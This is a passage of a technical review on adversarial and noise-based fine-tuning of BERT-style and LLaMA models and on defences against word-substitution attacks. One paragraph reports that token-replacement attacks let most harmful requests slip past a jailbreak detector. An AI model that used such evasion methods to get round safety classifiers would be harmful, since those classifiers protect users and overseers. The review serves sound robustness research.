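Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT (340 million parameters) on the 2,500 sentence pairs of RTE. They repeated the run 25 times with different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new classification layer. Accuracy averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the choice of seed alone can produce differences as large as many published gains. The models scored 95.9% on the training pairs, almost 26 points higher, so they had memorised much of the data.

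*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) describes a second kind of damage, in which a pre-trained model can lose information in its inner layers that is useful for many tasks. When the model is trained on film reviews, the ordinary loss rewards only the information that bears on sentiment and does nothing to protect the rest. To measure the damage, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained one linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results on all six. SMART did better, and the paper's own methods, R3F and a variant called R4F, did better still.

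It is less clear that protecting these representations improves accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected this protection to matter especially when a multilingual model trains on English sentence pairs and then classifies pairs in 14 other languages. R3F raised average accuracy by 0.4 points in those languages and 0.3 points in English, so the benefit was hardly greater where forgetting should do the most harm.

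### SMART's proximal update

Jiang and colleagues built a direct restraint into SMART, alongside its smoothness term. Write θₜ for the model's parameters after step t. The next parameters are those that minimise

F(θ) + μ D(θ, θₜ),

where F is the training loss, including the smoothness term, and μ is 1. D is the average two-way divergence between the outputs of the new model and the old one on the same clean texts. It limits how far the outputs move, so a large change in the parameters costs nothing if the predictions stay the same.

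In practice the algorithm takes only one gradient step for each of these minimisations. Taken literally, the penalty would then do nothing, because the step starts at θ = θₜ, where D and its gradient are both zero. But SMART actually compares the new model with a running average of earlier ones,

θ̃ₜ = (1 − β) θₜ + β θ̃ₜ₋₁,

which starts at the pre-trained parameters. Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 for the rest.

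This average ties the model more firmly to its starting point when training is short. With 32 examples per step and six passes through the data, RTE takes about 470 steps, and the pre-trained parameters still make up about 40% of the average at the end. MNLI takes about 74,000 steps, and the pre-trained parameters' share becomes negligible within the first tenth of training. This may explain why the proximal step alone produced almost all of SMART's gain on RTE but little of it on MNLI.

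However, the proximal step is not essential on RTE, since the smoothness term alone also reached the full method's 71.2%. On MRPC, either part alone came within half a point of the full method. The two parts can evidently replace each other on small datasets, as expected if both work by limiting overfitting. Training BERT on several GLUE tasks together, which also helps when data is scarce, worked even better on RTE, raising accuracy to 79.1% without any perturbations. Liu and colleagues left the proximal step out of ALUM because it was slow and they found it largely unnecessary once they trained with the ordinary loss first.

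### Random noise instead of the worst case

R3F uses SMART's smoothness term but adds random noise to the embeddings instead of searching for an adversarial perturbation. It compares the model's outputs on the clean and noisy embeddings, with a noise scale of 0.00001 per entry, the same as SMART's radius. R4F does this too, and also limits how steeply the final classification layer can respond to its input. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes, so a training step takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes for ordinary fine-tuning, 4 for R3F and at least 6 for SMART or FreeLB.

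The table gives the best results on the development sets. QQP is the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The improved recipe trains for longer and corrects a known bias in the optimiser. The FreeLB and SMART figures come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| Ordinary, improved recipe | 92.2 | 69.4 | 96.9 |
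| FreeLB | 92.6 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| SMART | 92.4 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| R3F | 92.4 | 71.2 | 97.0 |

R3F's random noise did as well as SMART's worst-case search, and the best result for both on MNLI was 91.1%. Medians over ten runs are a fairer comparison. On MNLI, R3F's median was 91.1% and SMART's was 90.85%, while on SST-2 SMART led by 96.6% to 96.2%. The improved recipe for ordinary fine-tuning beat both on SST-2 with 96.9%, so part of the apparent gain from either method comes from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

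These results support the restraint account but make it harder to see what the noise does. By the trace formula, noise this small would add 0.01 to the loss only if the trace were about 100 million. With two categories, the gap between their scores would then have to change by about 20,000 per unit of distance, which is hard to believe.

Dropout is a possible explanation. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. Unless the software keeps the same units switched off in both passes, the two outputs would differ substantially even without noise, and R3F would be penalising disagreement between two randomly thinned copies of the network. The same could be true of SMART. Running both methods with the perturbation set to zero would show whether dropout is responsible.

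### Noise stability in every layer

Hua and colleagues also compare clean and noisy outputs, but they do so in every layer. They add Gaussian noise z at the first layer and penalise

Σ ‖fᵣ(x + z) − fᵣ(x)‖²,

where fᵣ is the output of layer r and the sum runs over all the layers from the first to the last. For small noise with variance σ², each term averages σ² times the sum of the squared slopes of that layer's output.

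Their comparison is the most informative for the restraint account because it includes several kinds of restraint and averages 25 runs of each. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100. The MRPC score is the average of accuracy and F1, a related measure.

| Fine-tuning of BERT-large | RTE | MRPC | STS-B |
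|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, three passes through the data | 70.1 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| Ordinary, four passes | 70.7 | 88.2 | 89.3 |
| Noise added, ordinary loss | 70.6 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| Weights pulled towards pre-trained values | 70.6 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Weights randomly reset to pre-trained values | 71.4 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| SMART | 72.2 | 87.9 | 90.1 |
| Noise stability in every layer | 73.3 | 88.5 | 90.2 |

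Random noise again did at least as well as the worst-case search, although its lead over SMART clearly exceeds chance only on MRPC. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because the random-noise method penalises every layer while SMART penalises only the final output. JacHess also penalises every layer, and its earlier success suggests that the extra layers may matter more than the direction of the noise.

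The benefit came from penalising differences between the model's outputs on clean and noisy inputs. Training on noisy inputs alone helped very little. A theoretical reason, according to Hua and colleagues, is that adding noise to the ordinary loss penalises curvature where the loss curves upwards but rewards it where the loss curves downwards, whereas a squared difference between outputs can never be negative. Holding the weights near their pre-trained values also helped less than stabilising the outputs, so staying close to the original model explains at most part of the benefit.

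The effect on memorisation varied by task. On RTE, noise stability lowered training accuracy from 95.9% to 90.7% while raising accuracy on new pairs, which is consistent with reduced overfitting. On MRPC, the training score barely changed (96.6 to 96.7), but the score on new pairs rose by 0.9 points. A follow-up, *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022), adds a version that draws the noise so that the perturbed point is more likely to resemble real data.

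### Where the worst-case direction does matter

The results of the random-noise test are different for older models. In the LSTM of Miyato and colleagues, worst-case perturbations reduced error more than random noise did on both film reviews and the Wikipedia pages. On the Wikipedia pages, noise cut the error rate by 0.05 percentage points, worst-case perturbations with labels by 0.11, and virtual adversarial training by 0.14.

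The size of the perturbation may explain the conflict. Miyato and colleagues used a radius large enough for a worst-case perturbation to raise the loss noticeably, so the perturbation's direction should matter. At SMART's smaller radius, neither noise nor a worst-case perturbation is likely to change the loss much.

*Small Data, Big Noise* offers some support. Its experiments fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Accuracy was 66.4% without perturbations. With one worst-case gradient step, it was 67.4% at SMART's radius of 0.00001 per entry, well within the variation between runs, and 72.9% at a radius of 0.0001. At 0.01 it fell to 4.4%. These figures suggest that a perturbation as small as SMART's has little effect when the loss does not compare two outputs,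 but they need some caution because another table in the same paper gives 57.6% for what appears to be the same set-up.

### Noise in instruction tuning

Random noise led to larger gains in experiments with larger models. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning language models to follow instructions, but otherwise kept the ordinary loss. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. For LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, adding noise raised the win rate from 29.8% to 64.7%. On three other instruction datasets, the win rate rose by 8 to 9 points.

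The model trained with noise also wrote answers almost three times as long, and AlpacaEval tends to favour longer answers, but length alone does not explain the gain. When Jain and colleagues forced an ordinary LLaMA-1 model to write equally long answers, its win rate rose from 32.4% to 38.6%, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with noise. In a blind comparison of 140 pairs of answers, human judges preferred the noise-trained model's answer 88 times and called 22 pairs a draw, although the judges were Jain and colleagues themselves.

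Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting, though they say they have no conclusive explanation of why the method works. The model trained with noise fitted its training answers less closely, copied fewer of their exact word sequences, and had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. On another dataset, random noise raised the share of wins from 62.3% to 67.5%, while tuned FreeLB raised it only to 63.5%, so searching for a worst case seems to have been a disadvantage here.

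A control experiment in NEFTune is also relevant to the idea that perturbations help by rearranging word embeddings. With ChatGPT as the judge, noise raised the win rate from 48.3% to 62.6% when all parameters were trainable, and to 61.1% when the embeddings were frozen. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from later layers. But NEFTune barely changed scores on multiple-choice tests, so its results are better evidence about the style and fullness of answers than about clean accuracy.

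The 2026 experiments in *Small Data, Big Noise* show no consistent winner. The table covers two question-answering tasks with only 200 training examples each. The first column gives the percentage of answers that match exactly, and the second gives a word-overlap score.

| Fine-tuning with LoRA | SQuAD, LLaMA-3.2 (1 billion) | TweetQA, LLaMA-2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9 | 68.1 |
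| NEFTune | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| FreeLB | 57.0 | 76.6 |
| SMART | 52.6 | 66.7 |

NEFTune helped slightly on both tasks, FreeLB helped greatly on one and hurt on the other, and SMART hurt on both. Wang and Lin also obtained mixed results in 2025, so the gains reported for BERT and RoBERTa do not carry over automatically.

Another result in the paper does not fit the overfitting account well. On a small part of Banking77, training with worst-case perturbations raised the clean accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, by 23.6 points with LoRA but by only 1.3 points with full fine-tuning. If the perturbations helped by reducing overfitting, full fine-tuning should have gained more, because it has far more parameters with which to memorise. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning overfits the perturbed examples as well. The LoRA models may also have been undertrained, and the higher loss on perturbed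 inputs may have made them learn faster. Training LoRA models for longer without perturbations would test this.

### Flat minima

Flatness concerns perturbations to a network's weights rather than its inputs. A large network can fit its training data with many different sets of weights, some at flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and others at sharp minima, where such changes raise it steeply. Flatness might help on new data because the loss on new texts is a slightly shifted version of the training loss. If the shift moves the minimum by 0.1 along one weight, the loss rises by 0.5 where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 where it is 1.

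Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for flat minima with the same kind of inner search as adversarial training:

minimise over w: max L(w + e) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ,

where w stands for all the weights and L is now the average loss over a batch of texts. Each training step works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the weights.
2. Move a distance ρ along it, to the approximate worst point nearby.
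3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay applied this to T5, a family of Google language models, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021). The second gradient would normally double the computation, but they calculated the first one on a quarter of the batch, so training was only about 25% slower. The table gives average scores on GLUE and on SuperGLUE, a harder collection of the same kind.

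| T5 size | SuperGLUE, ordinary | SuperGLUE, SAM | GLUE, ordinary | GLUE, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 67.7 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| 250 million | 75.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| 800 million | 84.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 | 88.3 |
| 3 billion | 87.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 90.2 |

SAM improved the average score at every model size without perturbing any inputs. It also helped the models answer factual questions from memory. With SAM, for example, the 250-million-parameter model answered 17.4% of trivia questions exactly right, compared with 15.3% without it. When Bahri and colleagues reduced the training data for these questions, the relative gain was often largest at around 20% of the full set.

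The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment once, chose the best checkpoint separately for each task, and tried several values of ρ on SuperGLUE. Scores on some tasks also fell. For example, the smallest model's accuracy on RTE dropped from 74.0% to 70.4% in the GLUE run.

### Turning an input perturbation into a weight perturbation

SAM would help to explain perturbation terms if shifting the embeddings amounted to shifting the weights, and for a linear first layer it does. Suppose that layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Perturbing the input gives W(x + r) = Wx + Wr. The original input gives the same result if the matrix changes to W + Δ, with

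Δ = W r xᵀ / ‖x‖².

Multiplying Δ by x gives Wr, because xᵀx = ‖x‖². The size of this weight perturbation is ‖Wr‖/‖x‖.

In the logistic classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and input x = (1, 0.5), a change to the weights can lower the score as much as a change to the input. The worst input perturbation of length 0.2 lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.05. Changing the weights to (1.64, −1.18) instead, a move of length 0.4, lowers it by the same amount.

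In a text model, looking up the embeddings is a linear first layer. Zhu and colleagues write it as X = VZ, where V has one column for each token in the vocabulary and Z records which token occupies each position. If no token occurs twice in the text, adding a vector to a token's embedding is the same as adding it to that token's column of V, so the two perturbations have the same length whatever layers come afterwards. If the loss on such a text stays low under every weight change of length ρ, it also stays low under every embedding perturbation of length ρ.

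The converse does not hold, since a model can be stable under changes to its embeddings and still be very sensitive to changes in its deeper weights. SAM also does not fully satisfy the premise, because it finds one weight change that raises the average loss over a batch, while adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each text. Shifting the embedding of "good" may raise the loss on one review but not on another. Even so, Bahri and colleagues cite work on images in which SAM made a network's output more nearly linear in its input and improved accuracy on corrupted images, so flattening the loss over the weights can affect sensitivity to inputs in practice.

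### The rescaling objection

Flatness has a weakness as an explanation because it depends on how the weights are scaled. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and should learn to output the input unchanged. For an input of 1, its loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs for every input, so they must do equally well on new data. Yet the largest curvature of the loss, which is a² + b² at these minima, is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. A weight change of length 0.1 can raise the loss to about 0.01 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second.

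Language models can be rescaled in the same way. LoRA adds a product of two matrices to the original weights, so multiplying one matrix by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the output unchanged. Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings to prevent this kind of rescaling.

ASAM, an adaptive version of SAM, is designed to make the radius independent of the scale of the weights. Bahri and colleagues report that it beat ordinary SAM on several image tasks. In the two-weight example, measuring each change as a fraction of the weight it alters makes the solutions equally flat. Showing that perturbation terms work by finding flatter minima would require a correction of this kind, since a model trained with perturbations might otherwise look flatter only because its weights had settled at a different scale.

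## From perturbed vectors to replaced words

Steadier fine-tuning and flatter minima do not explain why training on shifted embeddings should protect against replaced words. The simplest explanation would be that the training region already contains the embeddings of the attacker's replacement words.

### The inclusion argument

Let *s* be the embeddings of a text, and let A be the finite set of embeddings that an attacker can reach by replacing words. Training searches a region B around *s*. If B contains every point in A, then

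max L(s′, y) over all s′ in B ≥ max L(s′, y) over all s′ in A,

because searching more points cannot lower the maximum. Suppose the left side is below log 2, about 0.69. The correct label then has a probability above one half everywhere in B, so no permitted replacement can change the prediction.

The argument needs an exact inner maximisation, which *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* calls generally infeasible for deep models. Gradient steps find some point in B, but its loss may be lower than the maximum, and even lower than the loss an attacker can cause. Certified defences instead compute an upper bound on the maximum. Even with exact maximisation, a low worst-case loss on the training texts does not guarantee a low one on new texts.

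The argument also needs B to contain all of A, and this depends only on distances.

### One radius for a whole text

Suppose an attacker replaces five words, and each replacement moves one embedding by a distance of 1. The five changes affect different entries of *s*, so their squared lengths add up, and the whole text moves by √5, or about 2.24. If each word has its own radius of 1, the training region contains the attacked text. If the radius of 1 applies to the whole text, the region contains the text with any one of the five replacements, but not with two or more, because two move the text by √2, or about 1.41.

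Raising the radius for the whole text to 2.24 would bring all five replacements within it. But the search could then apply the full 2.24 to one word, moving it more than twice as far as a synonym would, perhaps as far as an antonym. Long texts make this problem worse because they need a larger radius. The film reviews in the comparison by Li and colleagues average 208 words, and the attacker could replace a tenth of them. Twenty-one replacements of length 1 produce a combined shift of 4.6.

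Most of the methods described so far use one radius for the whole text. TAVAT does too, although Li and Qiu objected to such a limit. SMART and ALUM limit each entry separately, so the number of replaced words makes no difference to them, but their limit is only 0.00001.

### How far apart words are

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token vectors to its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. SMART's limit on perturbations is 3,000 times smaller than the smallest distance. The distances will differ in the larger models SMART used, but probably not by a factor of thousands.

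The Euclidean distance between two vectors is never smaller than the largest entry of their difference in absolute value, so these figures are also lower bounds on the Euclidean distances. The perturbation length of 0.003 used by Altinisik and colleagues would be a tenth of the distance between the closest pair.

In the LSTM of Miyato and colleagues, the radius of 5 was too short to turn "good" into "bad", or even to reach closer words. Before adversarial training, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of 0.244. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that the Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine. That gives 0.70 here, or 11.2 for vectors with the typical length of 16. The radius applies to the entire review and is less than half the distance to this one neighbour.

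Attackers often measure the distance between words in a different embedding space from the classifier's. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), for example, treats two words as synonyms if they lie within 0.5 of each other in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, after an adjustment that separates antonyms. The same two words may be much closer together or further apart in the classifier's embeddings.

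A radius therefore has to be compared with the distances between word vectors in the model it is meant to protect. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) made this comparison for a toy classifier of toxic comments. A limit of 0.001 per vector entry was enough to reach the closest synonyms in that classifier, whereas the same limit reaches no other token in BERT-tiny.

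The same work tested a detector of requests meant to obtain harmful answers from a language model. A gradient search could shift the embeddings of 20 requests by up to 0.5 in total, but it lowered the detector's average score only from 3.681 to 3.675, and no request escaped detection. When an attacker replaced tokens with similar ones in up to ten steps, 93% of 30 requests escaped, and all of them did when the attacker could use gradients. Neither replacement attack required the request to keep its meaning, so some successes may have removed the harmful content. Even so, the detector's stability under small embedding shifts gave it very little protection against replaced words.

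### Larger radii and FreeLB++

Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve generalisation, not security, so they had no reason to choose a radius large enough to include an attacker's replacement words. In 2021, Li and colleagues tested whether a larger region would protect better. Their version, FreeLB++, omits the projection that keeps the perturbation within ε. Each search step has length α, so after t steps the perturbation is at most about tα long, and the number of steps, rather than ε, limits its size.

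The table shows their results for BERT on news articles. BERT-Attack is a word-substitution attack that takes its replacements from a language model's guesses.

| Training and radius | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| PGD-K, 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD-K, 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD-K, 1 or no limit | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
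| FreeLB, 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB, 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB, 1 or no limit | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

A larger radius helped both methods against TextFooler. Against BERT-Attack, a larger radius helped PGD-K, but FreeLB did best at the smallest radius. A radius of 1 gave the same results as no limit, presumably because the perturbations in these runs never grew longer than 1.

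As the number of steps increased, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, and accuracy under attack peaked at 10 for PGD-K and 30 for FreeLB. Li and colleagues suggest that longer searches produce examples too unlike the original texts. In *SemRoDe*, for example, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran about 30 steps of length 5 on a news item and then replaced each perturbed embedding with a matching token. This changed the statement that Tiger Woods had "already lost out on the majors" to "strong lost partners love the majors".

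The benefit of FreeLB++ also varies with the data. On short film-review snippets, Formento and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks only from 13.8% to 16.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2%.

Inclusion does not explain the pattern in the table. PGD-K gained 26.1 points against TextFooler, 24.5 of them at a radius of 0.1. If distances in the standard BERT resemble those in BERT-tiny, a ball of that size contains no replacement for more than half of the tokens, and it is too small to contain the dozen simultaneous replacements that the attacker could make in a typical article.

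### One search step or several

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) examined how much the search itself matters. They computed perturbations for 1,000 film reviews with one gradient step and with several, then compared the signs of their entries. The signs agreed in over 90% of entries, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the entries are roughly Gaussian, 90% agreement corresponds to an angle of only 18° between the two perturbations.

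The loss must therefore be close to linear over the distance these searches cover, so the extra steps would add little. Both searches could still agree without finding the true maximum, since they start from nearly the same place and could miss the same distant peak.

Yang and colleagues built a defence on this result. It begins from a starting point at most 0.05 away and takes one step of length 0.2, so the perturbation of the whole text is at most 0.25 long. The starting point reuses the signs from the previous pass through the data, because 77% to 97% of them stay the same from one pass to the next. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. QNLI is a task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

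| Training | Film reviews | News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| Five search steps | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| One step, random start | 67.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| One step, start from previous pass | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

These figures do not show that one step is better than five, because the single-step models trained for 30 passes through the data and the five-step models for 10. The two schedules take the same computing time, but the single-step models had three times as many parameter updates, and their accuracy under attack rose quickly in the early passes. The five-step results also come from an earlier paper. A fair test would train every method, including ordinary fine-tuning, for 30 passes.

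Still, a large gain with such a short perturbation is further evidence against inclusion. The film reviews average 268 words, and an attack that replaces many of them is very unlikely to stay within a total shift of 0.25. Accuracy on these reviews also rose from 0.4% to 46.8% against GBDA, an attack that uses the model's gradients.

### How a small ball could cover a longer move

A region can cover the *effect* of a replacement without containing the replacement itself. Suppose an attack shifts the embeddings by δ, at an angle θ to the gradient g. If the loss is nearly linear, the attack raises it by about

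g · δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

while the worst-case perturbation of length ε raises it by ε‖g‖. The two are equal when ε = ‖δ‖ cos θ.

Attackers have to choose from existing words, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions few words lie in the direction of the gradient. If five replacements produced a total shift of 2.24 at an angle of 84° to the gradient, where the cosine is about 0.1, they would raise the loss only as much as a worst-case perturbation of length 0.23. Training at that radius would expose the model to an equally harmful change, though the replaced words lie far outside the ball.

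This explanation relies on the loss staying nearly linear all the way to the replaced words. One-step and multi-step searches agree, but this supports linearity only within the small region they search. A skilled attacker also looks for replacements at smaller angles to the gradient, as HotFlip does explicitly. Measuring these angles for successful attacks, before and after perturbation training, would test the explanation directly.

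### Perturbations that point towards words

Instead of changing the radius, some researchers changed the shape of the region. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, who wrote *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), allowed only perturbations built from directions towards existing words. For a word with embedding w and a neighbour with embedding wₖ, the direction is

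dₖ = (wₖ − w) / ‖wₖ − w‖,

and the perturbation of the word is r = Σ αₖ dₖ, summed over its ten nearest neighbours. One gradient step chooses all the weights αₖ in the text together, and a single radius limits their combined size.

Sato and colleagues' restricted perturbations did about as well as unrestricted ones, and sometimes better. On long film reviews, the LSTM's error rate was 7.05% without perturbations, 6.12% with the unrestricted perturbations of Miyato and colleagues, and 6.08% with restricted ones. On short reviews, the corresponding rates were 17.36%, 15.84% and 14.24%. On Wikipedia pages, however, restricted perturbations gave a slightly higher error rate than no perturbations (0.99% against 0.94%). Sato and colleagues had expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, and concluded that the positions of real word vectors contain useful information.

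They did not measure accuracy under attack, and the inclusion argument does not hold for their region. Every dₖ has length 1, so the formula does not account for the distance to the neighbour, and the sum of ten directions will rarely end at a word. A weight can also be negative, which points the perturbation away from the neighbour.

Nearest neighbours are not always synonyms either. In one positive review, the perturbation pointed from "better" towards "worse", and training should not erase the distinction between those words.

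### Synonym hulls

A more exact solution starts from a list of synonyms. If a word and its synonyms have embeddings v₁, …, v_T, their convex hull is the set of all weighted averages

Σ βⱼ vⱼ, with every βⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ βⱼ = 1.

Putting all the weight on one synonym gives that synonym's embedding, so the hull contains every replacement on the list. Each word has its own hull, so the number of replaced words no longer matters. Dong and colleagues argue that a training region should include every replacement and otherwise be as small as possible. The hull is the smallest convex region that includes them all.

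Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) introduced DNE in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. DNE draws the weights βⱼ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to 1. A setting controls whether most of the weight falls on one word or spreads over several. Gradient steps then adjust the weights to raise the loss, and a softmax keeps the result inside the hull. When the trained model classifies a text, it averages its predictions over 16 such random mixtures.

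The random mixtures complicate inclusion because, if an attacker has changed "perfect" to "spotless", the model mixes in synonyms of "spotless", some of which may not be synonyms of "perfect". DNE therefore trains on a larger hull that also contains the synonyms of each synonym. Without this extension, accuracy under a genetic algorithm attack fell by 45.0 points from 75.4%. Leaving out the gradient search lowered it by 34.6 points. The drop without the extension is the best experimental support for the inclusion argument, because protection fell sharply when the training region no longer covered the points that the model processed in use.

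ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, searches the hull for the mixture that changes the output most, but subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights,

H(β) = −Σ βⱼ log βⱼ.

The entropy is zero when all the weight is on one word and largest when every word has equal weight, so the penalty favours solutions close to a real word replacement. The perturbation term is the divergence between the outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs, with a weight of 4.

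The table compares both methods with ordinary training. The attack is the genetic algorithm, which uses a language model to reject replacements that do not fit their context.

| Model and data | Clean, ordinary | Clean, defended | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE: LSTM, film reviews | 89.8% | 88.2% | 2.1% | 80.5% |
| DNE: BERT, sentence pairs | 90.5% | 89.3% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
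| ASCC: LSTM, film reviews | 88.5% | 82.5% | 1.0% | 79.0% |
| ASCC: BERT, film reviews | 92.2% | 77.5% | 16.4% | 70.2% |

Both methods protect well, but they lower clean accuracy, and ASCC lowers BERT's by almost 15 points. Perturbations in a small ball, by contrast, usually raise BERT's clean accuracy. The two benefits to be explained, robustness and higher clean accuracy, therefore seem to come from perturbing within different regions.

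The tests of Dong and colleagues don't clearly show that hulls are better than balls. The ball-based LSTM that reached only 20.1% in those tests had a radius of at most 1 per word, on normalised vectors. If distances were similar to those in the LSTM of Miyato and colleagues, where the nearest neighbour of "great" was 11.2 away, the ball contained no synonyms. In that case, the experiment compared a region that contains the replacements with one that does not, and provides little evidence about which shape is better.

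### When a hull is too large

The inclusion argument works in only one direction. A low loss everywhere in the region rules out a successful attack, but a high loss somewhere in it does not mean that an attack exists, because the point with the highest loss may not correspond to any text.

For a linear classifier, no point in the hull is worse than the worst real word. In the earlier example, the weights are w = (2, −1) and the word at x = (1, 0.5) has a score of 1.5. If its two synonyms are at (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), both at a distance of 0.5, their scores are 0.5 and 1, and any mixture of the three words has a score between 0.5 and 1.5. A ball of radius 0.5 around x, however, contains a point with a score of about 0.38. The smallest rectangle around the three words, a shape that some certified defences use, has a corner at (0.5, 1) with a score of 0, which is exactly on the decision boundary.

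A neural network's score can dip between two words, so a classifier may be right about both "perfect" and "spotless" but wrong about the point halfway between their vectors. Hull training makes the network correct that error, although no attacker could exploit it, and the correction may use up capacity that the task needs.

The entropy penalty in ASCC provides some evidence that this matters. The table shows how the penalty's weight affects a convolutional network on film reviews. The PWWS attack takes synonyms from the WordNet database.

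| Weight of the entropy penalty | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain hull) | 80.6% | 75.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 78.2% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 78.3% |

Moving the search from the interior of the hull towards real words improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The gains were smaller on sentence pairs, between 1 and 3 points. Too strong a penalty hurts performance, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the search focusing on finding a real word and no longer finding harmful perturbations.

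### When the attacker uses a different list

A hull covers only the replacements that the defender expects. To measure what happens when the attacker and defender use different synonyms, Li and colleagues trained BERT on news with three defences that need a synonym list, first using the attacker's own list and then one built from ordinary GloVe vectors.

| Defence | Under TextFooler, attacker's list | Under TextFooler, different list |
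|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 16 points, even though the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms for the words that appeared in both lists. FreeLB++, which uses no list, reached 51.5% accuracy in the same study, more than any of the three list-based defences achieved with the attacker's own list. Spelling attacks are also a problem, because a hull of synonyms contains no misspellings. More generally, Chai and colleagues point out that defences against attacks at one level, such as words, often fail against attacks at another, such as characters.

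Real attackers' lists may overlap far less than those in this test. Formento and colleagues compared four common sources of replacements. For each word, they divided the number of replacements that two sources share by the number of distinct replacements in the two combined. The average overlap between WordNet and TextFooler's source was 1.6%, and no pair of sources exceeded 10.4%.

Training on replacements from one source can protect a model against attacks that use another, so protection does not seem to depend on inclusion. In the same study, a perturbation term based on WordNet replacements raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 13.8% to 38.2% on short film reviews, while using TextFooler's own replacements in training gave 39.0%. The term penalises the average difference between the model's last-layer outputs on clean texts and on attacked ones. Formento and colleagues propose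 that word-substitution attacks of all kinds shift these outputs in similar ways, so a model can learn to resist the shift without having seen the particular words that cause it.

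## Extreme confidence and misleading robustness scores

A defence can raise accuracy under attack just by hiding the small drops in confidence that guide the attacker's search. Voting over altered copies of a text did this, and the same effect could explain the gains from perturbation terms.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) argues that extreme confidence can also hide these falls. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the category it predicts. A classifier is miscalibrated when its confidence does not match how often it is right, for example when it is 99.9% confident on average but right only 89% of the time. Raina and colleagues found that such a classifier can look up to three times as robust as an ordinary one while remaining just as easy to fool.

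### Changing the temperature

They showed this first without any new training. The temperature T is a number that divides a model's scores before they become probabilities:

p(positive | s) = exp(z₊/T) / (exp(z₊/T) + exp(z₋/T))

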